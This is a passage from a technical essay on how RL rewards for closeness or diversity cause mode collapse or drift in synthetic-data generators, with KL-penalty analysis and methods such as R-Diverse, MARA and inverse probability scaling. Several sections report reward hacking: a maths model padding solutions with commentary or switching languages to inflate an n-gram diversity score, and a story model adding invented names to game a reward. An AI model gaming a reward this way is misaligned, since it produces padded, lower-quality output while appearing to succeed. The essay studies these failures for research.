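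The solver answers each question several times to estimate its difficulty. If s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the question's score is min(s, 1 − s), which peaks at 0.5 when half of the attempts give that answer. The solver then trains on the questions, using its own most common answers as the labels.

For the repetition penalty, R-Zero groups the questions in a batch into clusters. The distance between two questions is one minus their BLEU score. Each question starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the closest clusters. *Questioning the Questions* (2026), which uses R-Zero's released code as a baseline, describes R-Zero's rule as average linkage, meaning that the distance between two clusters is the average distance between their members. The penalty for a question is

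penalty = size of its cluster / size of the batch.

In a batch of 100, a question alone in its cluster loses 0.01. A question in a cluster of 50 loses 0.5, which cancels the largest possible difficulty reward.

Li and colleagues found that this penalty fell during training while repetition increased. The average similarity between questions within an iteration rose, as did their similarity to questions from earlier iterations. They also asked GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated any of its three nearest predecessors. The share of duplicates in R-Zero's output rose from 71% to 84%.

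The batch penalty could not detect repeats of questions from earlier iterations, and BLEU could not reliably detect the same mathematics in different words. In one example, three questions from different iterations asked, in slightly different words, how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" keep the vowels apart. The batch penalty would never have compared them. In another example, two questions about colouring houses in a row so that neighbours differ had different numbers and stories but the same method of solution.

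R-Diverse changes the comparison set by adding a memory of questions from earlier iterations. It stores only those of suitable difficulty, with s between 0.3 and 0.8. Each new question pays a second penalty:

memory penalty = 0.5 × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, mean similarity − 0.25).

The first term penalises a close match to any one earlier question. The second penalises a question in a crowded region, even if it has no close match. The thresholds allow some similarity without a penalty. If the memory held A, B and C tickets in a ratio of 8:1:1, a new A ticket would lose 0.57, a B 0.40 and a C 0.36, while a recipe would lose nothing.

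R-Diverse also changes how similarity is measured. For each question, the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B writes a short Python function that solves it. The model is instructed to replace names such as "apples" with generic variables and to move the numbers out of the function's body. An embedding model for code then turns the function into a vector. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and motorcycles should produce nearly the same function and therefore similar vectors. R-Diverse uses these vectors for both the batch clusters and the memory penalty.

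The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for five iterations and averaged the solver's accuracy over seven maths benchmarks. R-Zero rose from the untrained model's 42.6 to 49.1 after three iterations, then fell to 42.9 after five. R-Diverse scored 50.7 after three iterations and 52.6 after five. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Zero's decline was much smaller, from 54.7 to 53.1, while R-Diverse reached 56.5. The share of questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse.

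The duplicate rates are more useful for comparing the systems than as absolute numbers. GPT-4o was instructed to choose "duplicate" when in doubt and to count any two questions that used the same core technique as duplicates. The memory also grows with each iteration, which makes a match more likely even if the generator doesn't change, but R-Diverse's rate still fell.

To find out what each part contributed, Li and colleagues removed parts of R-Diverse and trained the 4B model again.

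| Version | Average maths score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.6 | |
| No memory penalty or replay | 49.6 | −3.0 |
| No memory penalty | 49.9 | −2.7 |
| No highest-similarity term | 50.6 | −2.0 |
| No mean-similarity term | 50.6 | −2.0 |
| No replay of old questions | 51.2 | −1.4 |
| No skill measure | 50.5 | −2.1 |
| No translation into code | 50.8 | −1.8 |
| No comparison by embeddings | 51.1 | −1.5 |

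Replay draws 30% of the solver's training questions from the memory and is not part of the generator's reward. The memory penalty contributed somewhat more than the skill measure, which suggests that the choice of comparison set mattered at least as much as the measure. The effects of the two memory components partly overlap, since removing either one lowers the score by 2.0 points but removing both lowers it by only 2.7.

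These differences are small compared with the variation in the benchmarks. R-Diverse's score on the AIME 2025 benchmark ranged from 2.2 to 16.0 over five iterations. A swing that large moves the seven-benchmark average by about two points, as much as most of the changes in the table. Without AIME 2025, R-Diverse's average would have fallen slightly between the third and fourth iterations instead of rising. The gap of almost ten points between R-Diverse and R-Zero after five iterations is much harder to attribute to such variation.

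Repetition may not be the only reason for R-Zero's decline. Wei and colleagues trained the 8B model with R-Zero's reward but filtered out questions on which the solver's two most common answers were about equally frequent. On a different set of maths benchmarks, its average score peaked at 69.5% in the third round and was still 68.0% in the seventh. In a run with a weaker filter, the share of questions on which the solver's most common answer was correct fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth, so the solver was training on more wrong answers. R-Diverse reduced repetition, but the ablations don't show whether it also made the answers used for training more accurate.

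The skill measure is harder to transfer to other tasks than the memory penalty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing examples through code may not work where tasks are difficult to formalise. For example, no program solves a support ticket, but a designer could have a model summarise the action each ticket requires and then compare the summaries. The memory penalty needs only a similarity function, so a designer could add it to a closeness reward, but it would then also penalise the kinds of ticket that are most common in the target data.

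## Rewarding closeness alone

A generator rewarded only for closeness gains no extra reward for continuing to write the rarer kinds of target example. Without a KL penalty, it can get the highest possible reward by writing only the best-scoring kind. With a penalty, it still writes some of the other kinds, but often very rarely. The same is true of any reward that scores each example separately, such as a reward for quality, correctness or difficulty.

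### Why one kind can take everything

Let g(k) be the share of kind k in the generator's output and r(k) its reward. The generator's average reward is

J(g) = Σ g(k) r(k).

This sum is linear in the shares, so moving one percentage point of output from billing questions (B) to password complaints (A) adds the same amount to J however many A tickets the generator already writes. With the earlier mean-similarity scores (0.79 for A, 0.64 for B, 0.46 for C and 0.10 for X), that amount is 0.0015. Since the gain never shrinks and A has the highest score, J is highest when the generator writes only A tickets. J is then 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a generator that matches the target exactly.

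Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this outcome distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They stress that even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text, the optimum would still be the single best text, repeated. For the tickets, that text might be the blend of all three requests, which scores 0.84.

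If several outputs tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them is optimal. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyzes a reward that is 1 for a valid output and 0 for any other. A generator that repeats one valid answer gets the same reward as one that produces the full range of valid answers. The nearest-example score has the same property, since A, B and C all score 1, so a thousand password complaints get the same total as a thousand tickets in the target's proportions.

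Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, a paper on image generators, describe how the shares change during training with an idealised equation:

rate of change of g(k) = g(k) × (r(k) − average reward).

A kind of ticket becomes more common while its reward is above the generator's current average. Suppose the generator starts with 25% of each kind, which gives an average of 0.50. A and B both grow at first, and B reaches about 30%. Once the average passes B's reward of 0.64, B starts to shrink, and eventually only A is left. Someone who checked the output early would see fewer recipes and more billing questions, but little sign that the generator would end up producing only A.

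Image generators show the same pattern in practice. *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) compares 1,000 faces from an image model with 1,000 from a version trained on an aesthetic score alone. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new faces clustered tightly around the original model's highest-scoring one. The reward measured beauty rather than closeness to target data, but like a closeness reward, it scored each image separately.

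### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the objective becomes

J(g) = Σ g(x) r(x) − β Σ g(x) log(g(x) / ref(x)),

where ref(x) is the probability of text x under the reference model. The best generator for this objective has an exact formula, which takes four steps to derive.

1. Define a distribution g*(x) = ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
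2. Take logarithms and rearrange: r(x) = β [log g*(x) − log ref(x) + log Z].
3. Substitute this for r(x) in the objective. The terms in log ref(x) cancel, leaving J(g) = β log Z − β KL(g ‖ g*), where the last term is the KL divergence of g from g*.
4. The first term doesn't depend on g, and the divergence is zero only when g equals g*. So g* is the unique optimum.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior belief about which texts to write, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and g* is the posterior. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

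Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for another removes Z:

g*(x) / g*(y) = (ref(x) / ref(y)) × exp((r(x) − r(y)) / β).

The optimal ratio between the two texts' probabilities is their ratio under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. In the example, all tickets of one kind have the same reward, so the formula also gives the ratio between kinds. The table shows the optimal shares under the mean-similarity reward when each kind makes up 25% of the reference model's tickets.

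| β | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 28% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.04 | 98% | 2% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.00003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

At β = 0.01, an A ticket is about 3.3 million times more likely than a B ticket. A penalty strong enough to keep export requests (C) in the output also keeps recipes (X), which still make up 16% of the output when β is 1. The penalty has the same effect on both because the reference model writes them equally often.

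The row for β = 0.2 comes close to the target's 60%, 30% and 10% only by coincidence. If the reference model already wrote the three kinds in the target's proportions, training it with the same reward and β would move it to 79%, 19% and 3%. A designer who didn't know the true proportions couldn't tell which β to choose.

A strong penalty also limits what the generator can learn. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that raising β to 0.04 delayed a breakdown in training but substantially lowered accuracy.

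The optimal generator gives a nonzero probability to every text the reference model could write. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. At β = 0.01, the optimal generator would write about one export request in every 200 trillion tickets, so no dataset a company could generate would contain one.

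### GRPO weakens the penalty as the output narrows

The table assumes that training uses unscaled rewards. Standard GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation, σ, which shifts the balance between reward and penalty as if β were multiplied by σ. This is because maximising (reward / σ) − β × KL gives the same result as maximising reward − (βσ) × KL.

When each kind makes up 25% of the generator's output, the standard deviation of its rewards is about 0.26. In a large group, a nominal β of 0.1 then acts like 0.026. By the time the shares reach 79%, 18% and 3%, the standard deviation has fallen to about 0.08, and the same β acts like 0.008. The generator therefore doesn't settle at the shares the table gives for β = 0.1. It keeps narrowing, which weakens the penalty further. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation avoids this problem.

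### Large effects from small differences in reward

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the ratio formula to work out what a perfectly trained model would produce. They find that, at common settings, the optimum itself often has only one mode. In those cases, better optimisation would bring the model closer to collapse.

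Their main example uses a β of 0.001, which they call common. If the reference model is equally likely to write two texts and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward text becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a ratio they give as 2.6 × 10⁴³. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability widely, has the same weakness when it replaces the KL penalty, because the optimal probabilities are again exponential in the reward.

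This sensitivity also affects variety within a kind of ticket, which the ticket example cannot show. A real embedding model might score two password complaints 0.72 and 0.71 because of a trivial difference in wording. If the reference model wrote both equally often, then at β = 0.001 the generator would write the first about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as often as the second. A generator could therefore lose variety in wording even when the reward favoured no kind of ticket.

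The formula also shows when β changes which mode wins. Two texts are equally likely at the optimum if

r(y) − r(x) = β (log ref(x) − log ref(y)).

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with two good regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preferred region should change at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and in the simulation it changed between 0.15 and 0.10. Lowering β moved the model from one region to the other, and the model kept both only in a narrow range of β near the crossing point. For the tickets at β = 0.1, the reference model would have to write 27 times as many export requests as password complaints for the two to end up equally common.

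### Equal rewards preserve the reference model's proportions

When two texts have the same reward, the exponential term in the ratio formula equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that training with equal rewards never makes a rare good output more likely relative to a common one, whatever the value of β.

The nearest-example score removes nearly all the recipes and leaves the other kinds in proportion. Suppose the reference model writes 70% A, 20% B, 5% C (export requests) and 5% X (recipes). At β = 0.1, the optimum is 74% A, 21% B and 5% C, with almost no X. The target has twice as many export requests, and lowering β further does not add any. If the reference model instead wrote 25% of each kind, the same reward would produce a third of each genuine kind, which is more than three times too many export requests.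 The nearest-example score is much safer than the mean-similarity score, but it still depends on the reference model to get the proportions right.

When outputs are rewarded only for being valid, the best distribution approaches what Dymetman calls the "filtered model" as β approaches zero. This is the reference model with its invalid outputs removed. He also suggests choosing β to reach the share of valid outputs the designer wants. With rewards of 0 and 1, reaching 90% valid outputs requires a β of about 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's outputs are valid, but about 0.45 if half are. The same β can therefore have quite different effects on two generators.

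### The direction of the penalty

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(g ‖ ref), which averages over the generator's outputs. The forward KL, KL(ref ‖ g), averages over the reference model's outputs. The first section showed that a generator can drop half of what it used to produce while the reverse KL rises to only log 2. The forward KL would become infinite, because the reference model still produces the texts that the generator dropped.

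For this reason, people often describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering", and expect a forward KL penalty to prevent collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from a different problem, in which a distribution is too simple to match its target. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two peaks will cover one peak under reverse KL and spread across both under forward KL. A language model is far more flexible, so the result depends mostly on which distribution is best under the whole objective.

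With a forward penalty, that distribution is

g*(x) = β ref(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This optimum also keeps the reference model's ratios when rewards are equal, and it also concentrates on the highest reward when β is small. The table compares the two penalties for the tickets, with the mean-similarity reward and a reference model that writes 25% of each kind.

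| Penalty | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse, β = 0.1 | 79% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Forward, β = 0.1 | 76% | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| Reverse, β = 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.00003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Forward, β = 0.01 | 97% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The direction of the penalty does make a difference at β = 0.01. The forward penalty leaves about eight export requests in every thousand tickets, while the reverse penalty leaves none. But A still makes up 97% of the output, and the forward penalty preserves recipes almost as well as it preserves genuine tickets, because it protects whatever the reference model used to produce, including its mistakes.

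Other researchers think the direction of the KL divergence matters more. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that relying on reverse KL is a neglected cause of lost diversity in reasoning models. According to Dymetman, the paper's experiments with forward KL and a related divergence improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply during training but the forward KL much more slowly, and interprets the remaining gap as a sign of dropped modes.

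These results are compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis. A forward penalty can keep more of the reference model's range, especially when β is small, without making the objective favour an even spread over good outputs. Results from reasoning models apply only partly to a ticket generator. Reasoning models start with many valid ways to solve a problem, which are useful to preserve. A ticket generator may start with the wrong proportions, and a penalty in either direction would help preserve them.

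### Raising the reward of unlikely good outputs

GX-Chen and colleagues' repair, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all sufficiently good outputs become equally likely at the optimum. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold that separates good outputs from bad ones.
2. Among the good outputs in the batch, find the one that the reference model considers most likely. This is the anchor, z.
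3. Replace the reward of every good output x with r(z) + β (log ref(z) − log ref(x)).
4. Leave the rewards of all other outputs unchanged, and train as usual.

The less likely a good output is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. The bonus is sized so that substituting the new reward into the formula for the optimum cancels ref(x) and gives every good output a weight of ref(z) exp(r(z)/β).

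The reference model writes 70% A, 20% B and 5% C. With nearest-example rewards, β = 0.1 and each kind treated as a single text, MARA uses A as the anchor and keeps its reward at 1, but raises B's reward to 1.13 and C's to 1.26. At the optimum, the generator writes a third of each. The result would be the same with the mean-similarity score and a threshold of 0.4, because MARA discards the differences between scores above the threshold.

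The researchers tested MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, they asked Qwen2.5-3B to generate 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally if the format was correct. They trained with a range of β values and random seeds. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. With MARA, many runs produced both answers about equally often and still learned the format.

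In the second task, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer open-ended requests, with rewards from a model that predicts human preferences. They compared MARA with GRPO and the similar algorithm RLOO, using ten answers to each new request.

| Method | Reward from a second model | Variety of word sequences | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
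| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored higher on quality and on two of the three diversity measures, but embedding diversity stayed below its level before training. The gain in distinct answers with reverse KL was also smaller than the standard error of about 0.25. The embedding result is more worrying for synthetic data because MARA produced more varied wording but, by that measure, not more varied meaning.

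The third task was designing drug molecules, and it had two versions. In one, MARA found 6,834 different molecules with a reward above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, an established method. But MARA scored lower on a measure of how many structurally distinct groups the molecules covered, with 59 to REINVENT's 67. In the other version, the two methods scored about the same on this measure.

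Using MARA with a closeness reward would raise further difficulties. MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, not of kinds of text, so a kind with more acceptable wordings would get a larger share. Even equal shares of A, B and C would not match the target. The threshold also matters more than it does in a task with clear right answers. It would have to be below 0.46 to admit export requests, and any irrelevant text that scored above the threshold would be treated the same way. In their open-ended task, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the batch's rewards. Applied to mean similarity, that rule could exclude C entirely.

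Once a text passes the threshold, the bonus also removes the penalty's usual protection against strange text. At β = 0.01, a text whose log-probability under the reference model is 100 below the anchor's gets a bonus of 1, which exceeds the full range of the closeness score.

### Collapse that the objective does not ask for

A generator can also collapse further than its objective requires. In GX-Chen and colleagues' number task, the answers 1 and 2 earned the same reward, so the optimum kept the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s for every β. Yet most runs ended with only 1s, and others with only 2s. These runs cannot all have reached the same optimum, so the training process must have added to the collapse.

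Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse a model that assigns each possible outcome a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. When training follows the gradient of the average reward, the logarithm of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

g(i) × (r(i) − average) − g(j) × (r(j) − average).

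Each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability, so a common outcome pulls further ahead of a rare one even when both earn the same reward. Suppose the generator writes 40% A, 25% B, 10% C and 25% X, with nearest-example rewards. The average reward is 0.775, so A, B and C are all 0.225 above it. A's update is 0.09 and C's is 0.0225. A's lead over C therefore grows, but more slowly as the recipes disappear and the average approaches 1. In Liu and colleagues' equation, equally rewarded kinds would keep their ratio. The results differ because the two models translate updates into changes in probability differently, and a real language model follows neither exactly.

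Sinha and colleagues illustrated the effect on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Even with an entropy bonus, GRPO ended up choosing the first almost every time. It had found both early in training, so poor exploration couldn't explain the result.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each output's reward by the frequency of its outcome within the group. At equilibrium, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which language models must give as many valid explanations of some observations as possible. The share of valid explanations that the trained model found rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules.

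With the mean-similarity score, proportional shares for the tickets would be 40% A, 32% B, 23% C and 5% X. This prevents collapse but doesn't match the target, and it still produces some recipes because their reward isn't zero. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two texts count as the same outcome, and groups large enough to estimate frequencies. On the causal graphs, groups of four recovered only 18%. The scaled reward is no longer a per-example reward, because it depends on the rest of the group.

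Dymetman describes two other ways training can miss the optimum. One is that the model may be unable to represent it. In his toy problem, a sequence has three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and is valid if the first symbol equals the last. The model could see only the previous symbol when choosing the next, so it couldn't match the last symbol to the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have put about 49% on the six other valid sequences. When the same model was fitted to the filtered model by forward KL, its output was at best far more varied, but only 39% of it was valid.

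The other possibility is that the model can represent the optimum but training doesn't reach it. When Dymetman let the model see all earlier symbols, it still collapsed at small values of β, because the early updates pushed it towards a single valid sequence. Keeping the same reward and divergence but starting from a model already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

A designer can estimate whether a collapse comes from the objective or from something else. The optimal generator reweights the reference model's outputs by exp(r(x)/β), so the designer can sample texts from the reference model, apply those weights and calculate each kind of text's share of the total weight. If the trained generator's shares are similar, the objective itself favours the collapse, and more exploration or longer training will not help. If the generator is much narrower than the estimate, GRPO's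 normalisation, the learning dynamics or the limits of the model are more likely causes. The estimate becomes unreliable when β is very small, because a handful of texts then have almost all the weight.

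## Rewarding diversity alone

A generator rewarded only for diversity spreads its output over everything it can write, including texts unrelated to the task. It most often writes the texts that are least like the rest. This is as predictable as the collapse under a closeness reward, and the ticket example is small enough to calculate it exactly.

### The most diverse mix of tickets

Suppose each ticket's reward is its average distance from everything the generator currently writes. Training then lowers the average similarity between two tickets drawn at random from the output:

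S(g) = Σ g(i) g(j) s(i, j),

where g(i) is the share of kind i, s(i, j) is the similarity between kinds i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. The lowest value can be found in three steps:

1. For each kind, calculate its average similarity to the whole output, Σ g(j) s(i, j).
2. If one kind has a lower average than another, writing more of the first and less of the second lowers S. At the optimum, all the kinds that remain must therefore have the same average similarity to the output.
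3. Find weights w for which Σ w(j) s(i, j) = 1 for every kind i, then divide each weight by their total. If all the weights are positive, as they are here, the results are the optimal shares.

The weights are 0.47 for password problems (A), 0.47 for billing questions (B), 0.54 for export requests (C) and 0.85 for recipes (X). The table compares the resulting mix with some others. Shares are rounded to the nearest percent.

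| Output | A | B | C | X | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind only | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Target proportions | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0.71 |
| Most diverse mix without recipes | 32% | 32% | 37% | 0 | 0.62 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.45 |
| Most diverse mix | 20% | 20% | 23% | 37% | 0.43 |

The most diverse mix contains more recipes than any kind of genuine ticket. Even without recipes, it would contain almost four times as many export requests as the target.

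No single kind takes over, because the reward for a kind falls as it becomes more common. If recipes rose above 37% of the output, their reward would fall below that of the other kinds and their share would shrink again. But the target proportions are not stable either. When the generator matches the target, each kind's average similarity to the output equals its mean closeness score, so its diversity reward is one minus that score: 0.21 for A, 0.36 for B, 0.54 for C and 0.90 for X. The generator would therefore get the highest reward for writing a recipe.

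*Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) studies the same problem for animal and plant species. In its example of a pond with one species of newt and two similar species of frog, diversity is highest when newts make up 47.8% of the animals and each frog species 26.1%. The paper also proves that the same mix maximises every measure in a family of diversity measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare species. If a designer used one of these measures as the reward, changing that weight would not move the optimum back towards the target.

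The Vendi score has a similar optimum, though it doesn't belong to this family. At order 2, where it depends on the average squared similarity, the best mix is 22% A, 22% B, 25% C and 31% X. The determinant also rewards recipes, rising from 0.59 to 0.83 when a recipe replaces the billing question in a set of A, B and C.

A KL penalty slows the drift but doesn't change its direction. Suppose the reference model writes 70% A, 20% B, 5% C (export requests) and 5% X (recipes), and the reward is average distance. At β = 0.1, the generator settles at about 26% recipes and 14% export requests. The reward makes a neglected kind of ticket more common, but it also increases the irrelevant text about fivefold.

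### Why distance is cheapest off target

Genuine tickets resemble one another because they come from the same task. A text that differs too much from them is no longer a support ticket, whereas irrelevant text has no such limit. There are also far more kinds of irrelevant text than kinds of ticket. If the generator could write ten irrelevant kinds, each with a similarity of 0.1 to everything else, they would make up 85% of the most diverse mix. A hundred such kinds would make up 98%.

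Entropy bonuses run into the same problem when they spread a model's probability over more choices of the next token (a word or part of a word). *TRE* (2026) points out that a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens contains few sensible continuations, so much of the redistributed probability goes to invalid ones. The risk of an invalid token grows with the length of the text. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being invalid, a text of 1,000 tokens has only a 37% chance of containing none. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that after training with a plain entropy bonus, the probabilities were nearly uniform and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top.

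Good examples are also harder to write than varied ones. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that on difficult problems a model can earn a diversity reward much more easily than a reward for a correct answer, and therefore gives the diversity reward only to correct solutions.

### Training with no reward for quality

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares its main method, MoDA, which rewards both quality and diversity, with one version trained on diversity alone and another trained on quality alone. MoDA gives Qwen3-8B a numbered role in each prompt and samples six responses to the same request, one per role. A response's diversity score is half its cosine distance from the nearest of the other five.

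The diversity-only version had the best diversity scores of all the versions tested. Its accuracy with ordinary prompts was the lowest on seven benchmarks of general ability, including school maths and factual questions. When the prompts included the numbered roles used in training, its performance collapsed entirely.

The benchmarks measure whether answers are right, not whether synthetic examples resemble a target. Still, the experiment supports the prediction that a generator can score high on diversity with useless output. The paper lists irrelevant, malformed and needlessly long responses as ways to do this. Some of its other runs did reward quality, but the model still mixed languages unless a separate penalty discouraged it.

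### Exploits that survive a quality reward

Rewarding quality as well doesn't always prevent exploitation of the diversity score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested this with its method, DARLING, which multiplies a quality reward by a diversity score. DARLING normally uses a trained classifier to judge whether two responses differ in meaning. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences:

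diversity = four-word sequences found only in this response / all four-word sequences in this response.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition maths with eight solutions per problem and no KL penalty. The quality reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows average results on four maths benchmarks.

| Reward | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 128 attempts |
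|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × four-word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × difference in meaning | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The model often raised its word-sequence score by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty. In one published example, it followed its final answer with notes on lessons learned, similar problems that might come up and the question's difficulty.

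The formula rewards such padding. Suppose a solution contains 200 four-word sequences and half of them also appear in other solutions, giving a diversity score of 0.5. Adding commentary with 200 sequences that appear in no other solution raises the score to 0.75 without changing the mathematics. Multiplying by correctness does not prevent this, because the correctness check covers only the final answer.

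The 0.9-point loss on single attempts is too small to show much by itself, especially since three of the four benchmarks have only 30 questions each. The 4.4-point gap between the two diversity measures is more substantial. For synthetic data, the padding may matter more than either figure, because a model trained on these solutions would learn to pad its answers too.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, found a similar exploit. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write ten varied stories for each prompt, with rewards for quality and for variety in genre, tone, style and named entities such as characters. In the first version of the named-entity reward, each name's overlap was the share of the other nine stories that contained it, and the reward was

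(1 − average overlap of the story's names)⁵.

A story with four names, one of which appears in every other story, has an average overlap of 0.25 and scores 0.24. Adding four invented names halves the average overlap and raises the score to 0.51, even though the repeated name remains. The model learned to add names in this way during training. The number of different names in a set of ten stories rose from 28 to 62, while the number of repeated names fell only from 4.7 to 2.8.

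The researchers tried several repairs. Lowering the reward for stories with an unusual number of names still left 49 different names per set. Capping the number of names used to calculate the average worked better because it removed the benefit of adding names, which had been to dilute the repeated ones. With the cap set at the original model's usual number of names, the trained model used 26 different names per set and repeated only 1.5.

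### Optimising a prompt for diversity

A diversity score can also steer a generator without changing its weights. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (El-Hajjami and Salinesi, 2025) tested this with Synthline, a system that generates examples of software requirements. The language model GPT-4.1 nano wrote a batch of examples, criticised them and revised the prompt in response. After three rounds, Synthline kept the prompt whose examples had the highest average embedding distance from one another. The score did not measure whether the examples were realistic or correctly labelled.

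The researchers generated 500 examples per label with the same model, trained a small classifier on them and tested it on real requirements. They compared three ways of generating the data on four classification tasks. The table gives the classifier's F1 score out of 100.

| Task | One example per request | Twenty per request | Twenty, with optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security or not | 32.5 | 76.3 | 71.8 |
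| Quality requirement or not | 43.0 | 59.0 | 60.9 |
| Functional or not | 36.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
| Type of defect | 41.4 | 52.6 | 44.8 |

Prompt optimisation reduced repeated phrases in all four tasks, but its effect on the classifier varied. The classifier's score rose greatly in one task, changed little in another and fell in the other two, security requirements and defects. The drop on security requirements was about the size of the variation between training runs, and the drop on defects was larger. The experiment doesn't show whether wrong labels, unrealistic text or something else caused the losses.

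The optimised prompts also barely changed the average embedding similarity of the finished datasets, even though the procedure maximised embedding distance. On security requirements, for example, similarity fell from 0.293 to 0.290, possibly because the procedure measured distance within small batches, while the final measurement covered the whole dataset.

Asking for twenty examples in one request, with no diversity score, improved the classifier in every task and reduced average similarity by 22% to 28%. A model writing a list has the earlier items in its context and can avoid repeating them, while the request keeps it on the task. Nothing in this procedure rewards the model for moving further away.

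### Is this mode collapse?

The most diverse mix of tickets contains all three genuine kinds in nearly equal numbers, so it covers the whole target and doesn't fit the definition of mode collapse. Its fault is that 37% of the tickets are irrelevant, which is better called "drift". Severe drift can still make the target's modes hard to find. If a hundred irrelevant kinds were available, only about 17 tickets in every thousand would be genuine, even though the generator would not have concentrated on any one kind.

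A diversity reward can produce true mode collapse if its comparison set never changes. Distance from a fixed set of seed tickets is a per-example reward, so by the argument in the previous section, a generator without a KL penalty maximizes its reward by writing only the highest-scoring kind of example. If the seeds match the target's proportions and the score is average distance from them, the recipe scores highest.

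Average distance can also favour a few kinds of text when the comparison set changes. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) shows that the average squared distance between two random members of a population is twice the population's variance. For embeddings of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared distance, so average cosine distance equals the variance. It measures how widely the texts spread rather than how many kinds there are, so two pairs of duplicates scored higher than three different tickets in the earlier comparison with the determinant. *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (2024) gives an example with four species in which the best mix is half one extreme species and half the other, with none of the two in between.

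For the same reason, maximizing average distance excludes typical texts. The ticket that blends all three requests had the highest closeness score, 0.84, but the most diverse mix leaves it out because its average similarity to that mix would be 0.51, compared with 0.43 for the kinds already there.

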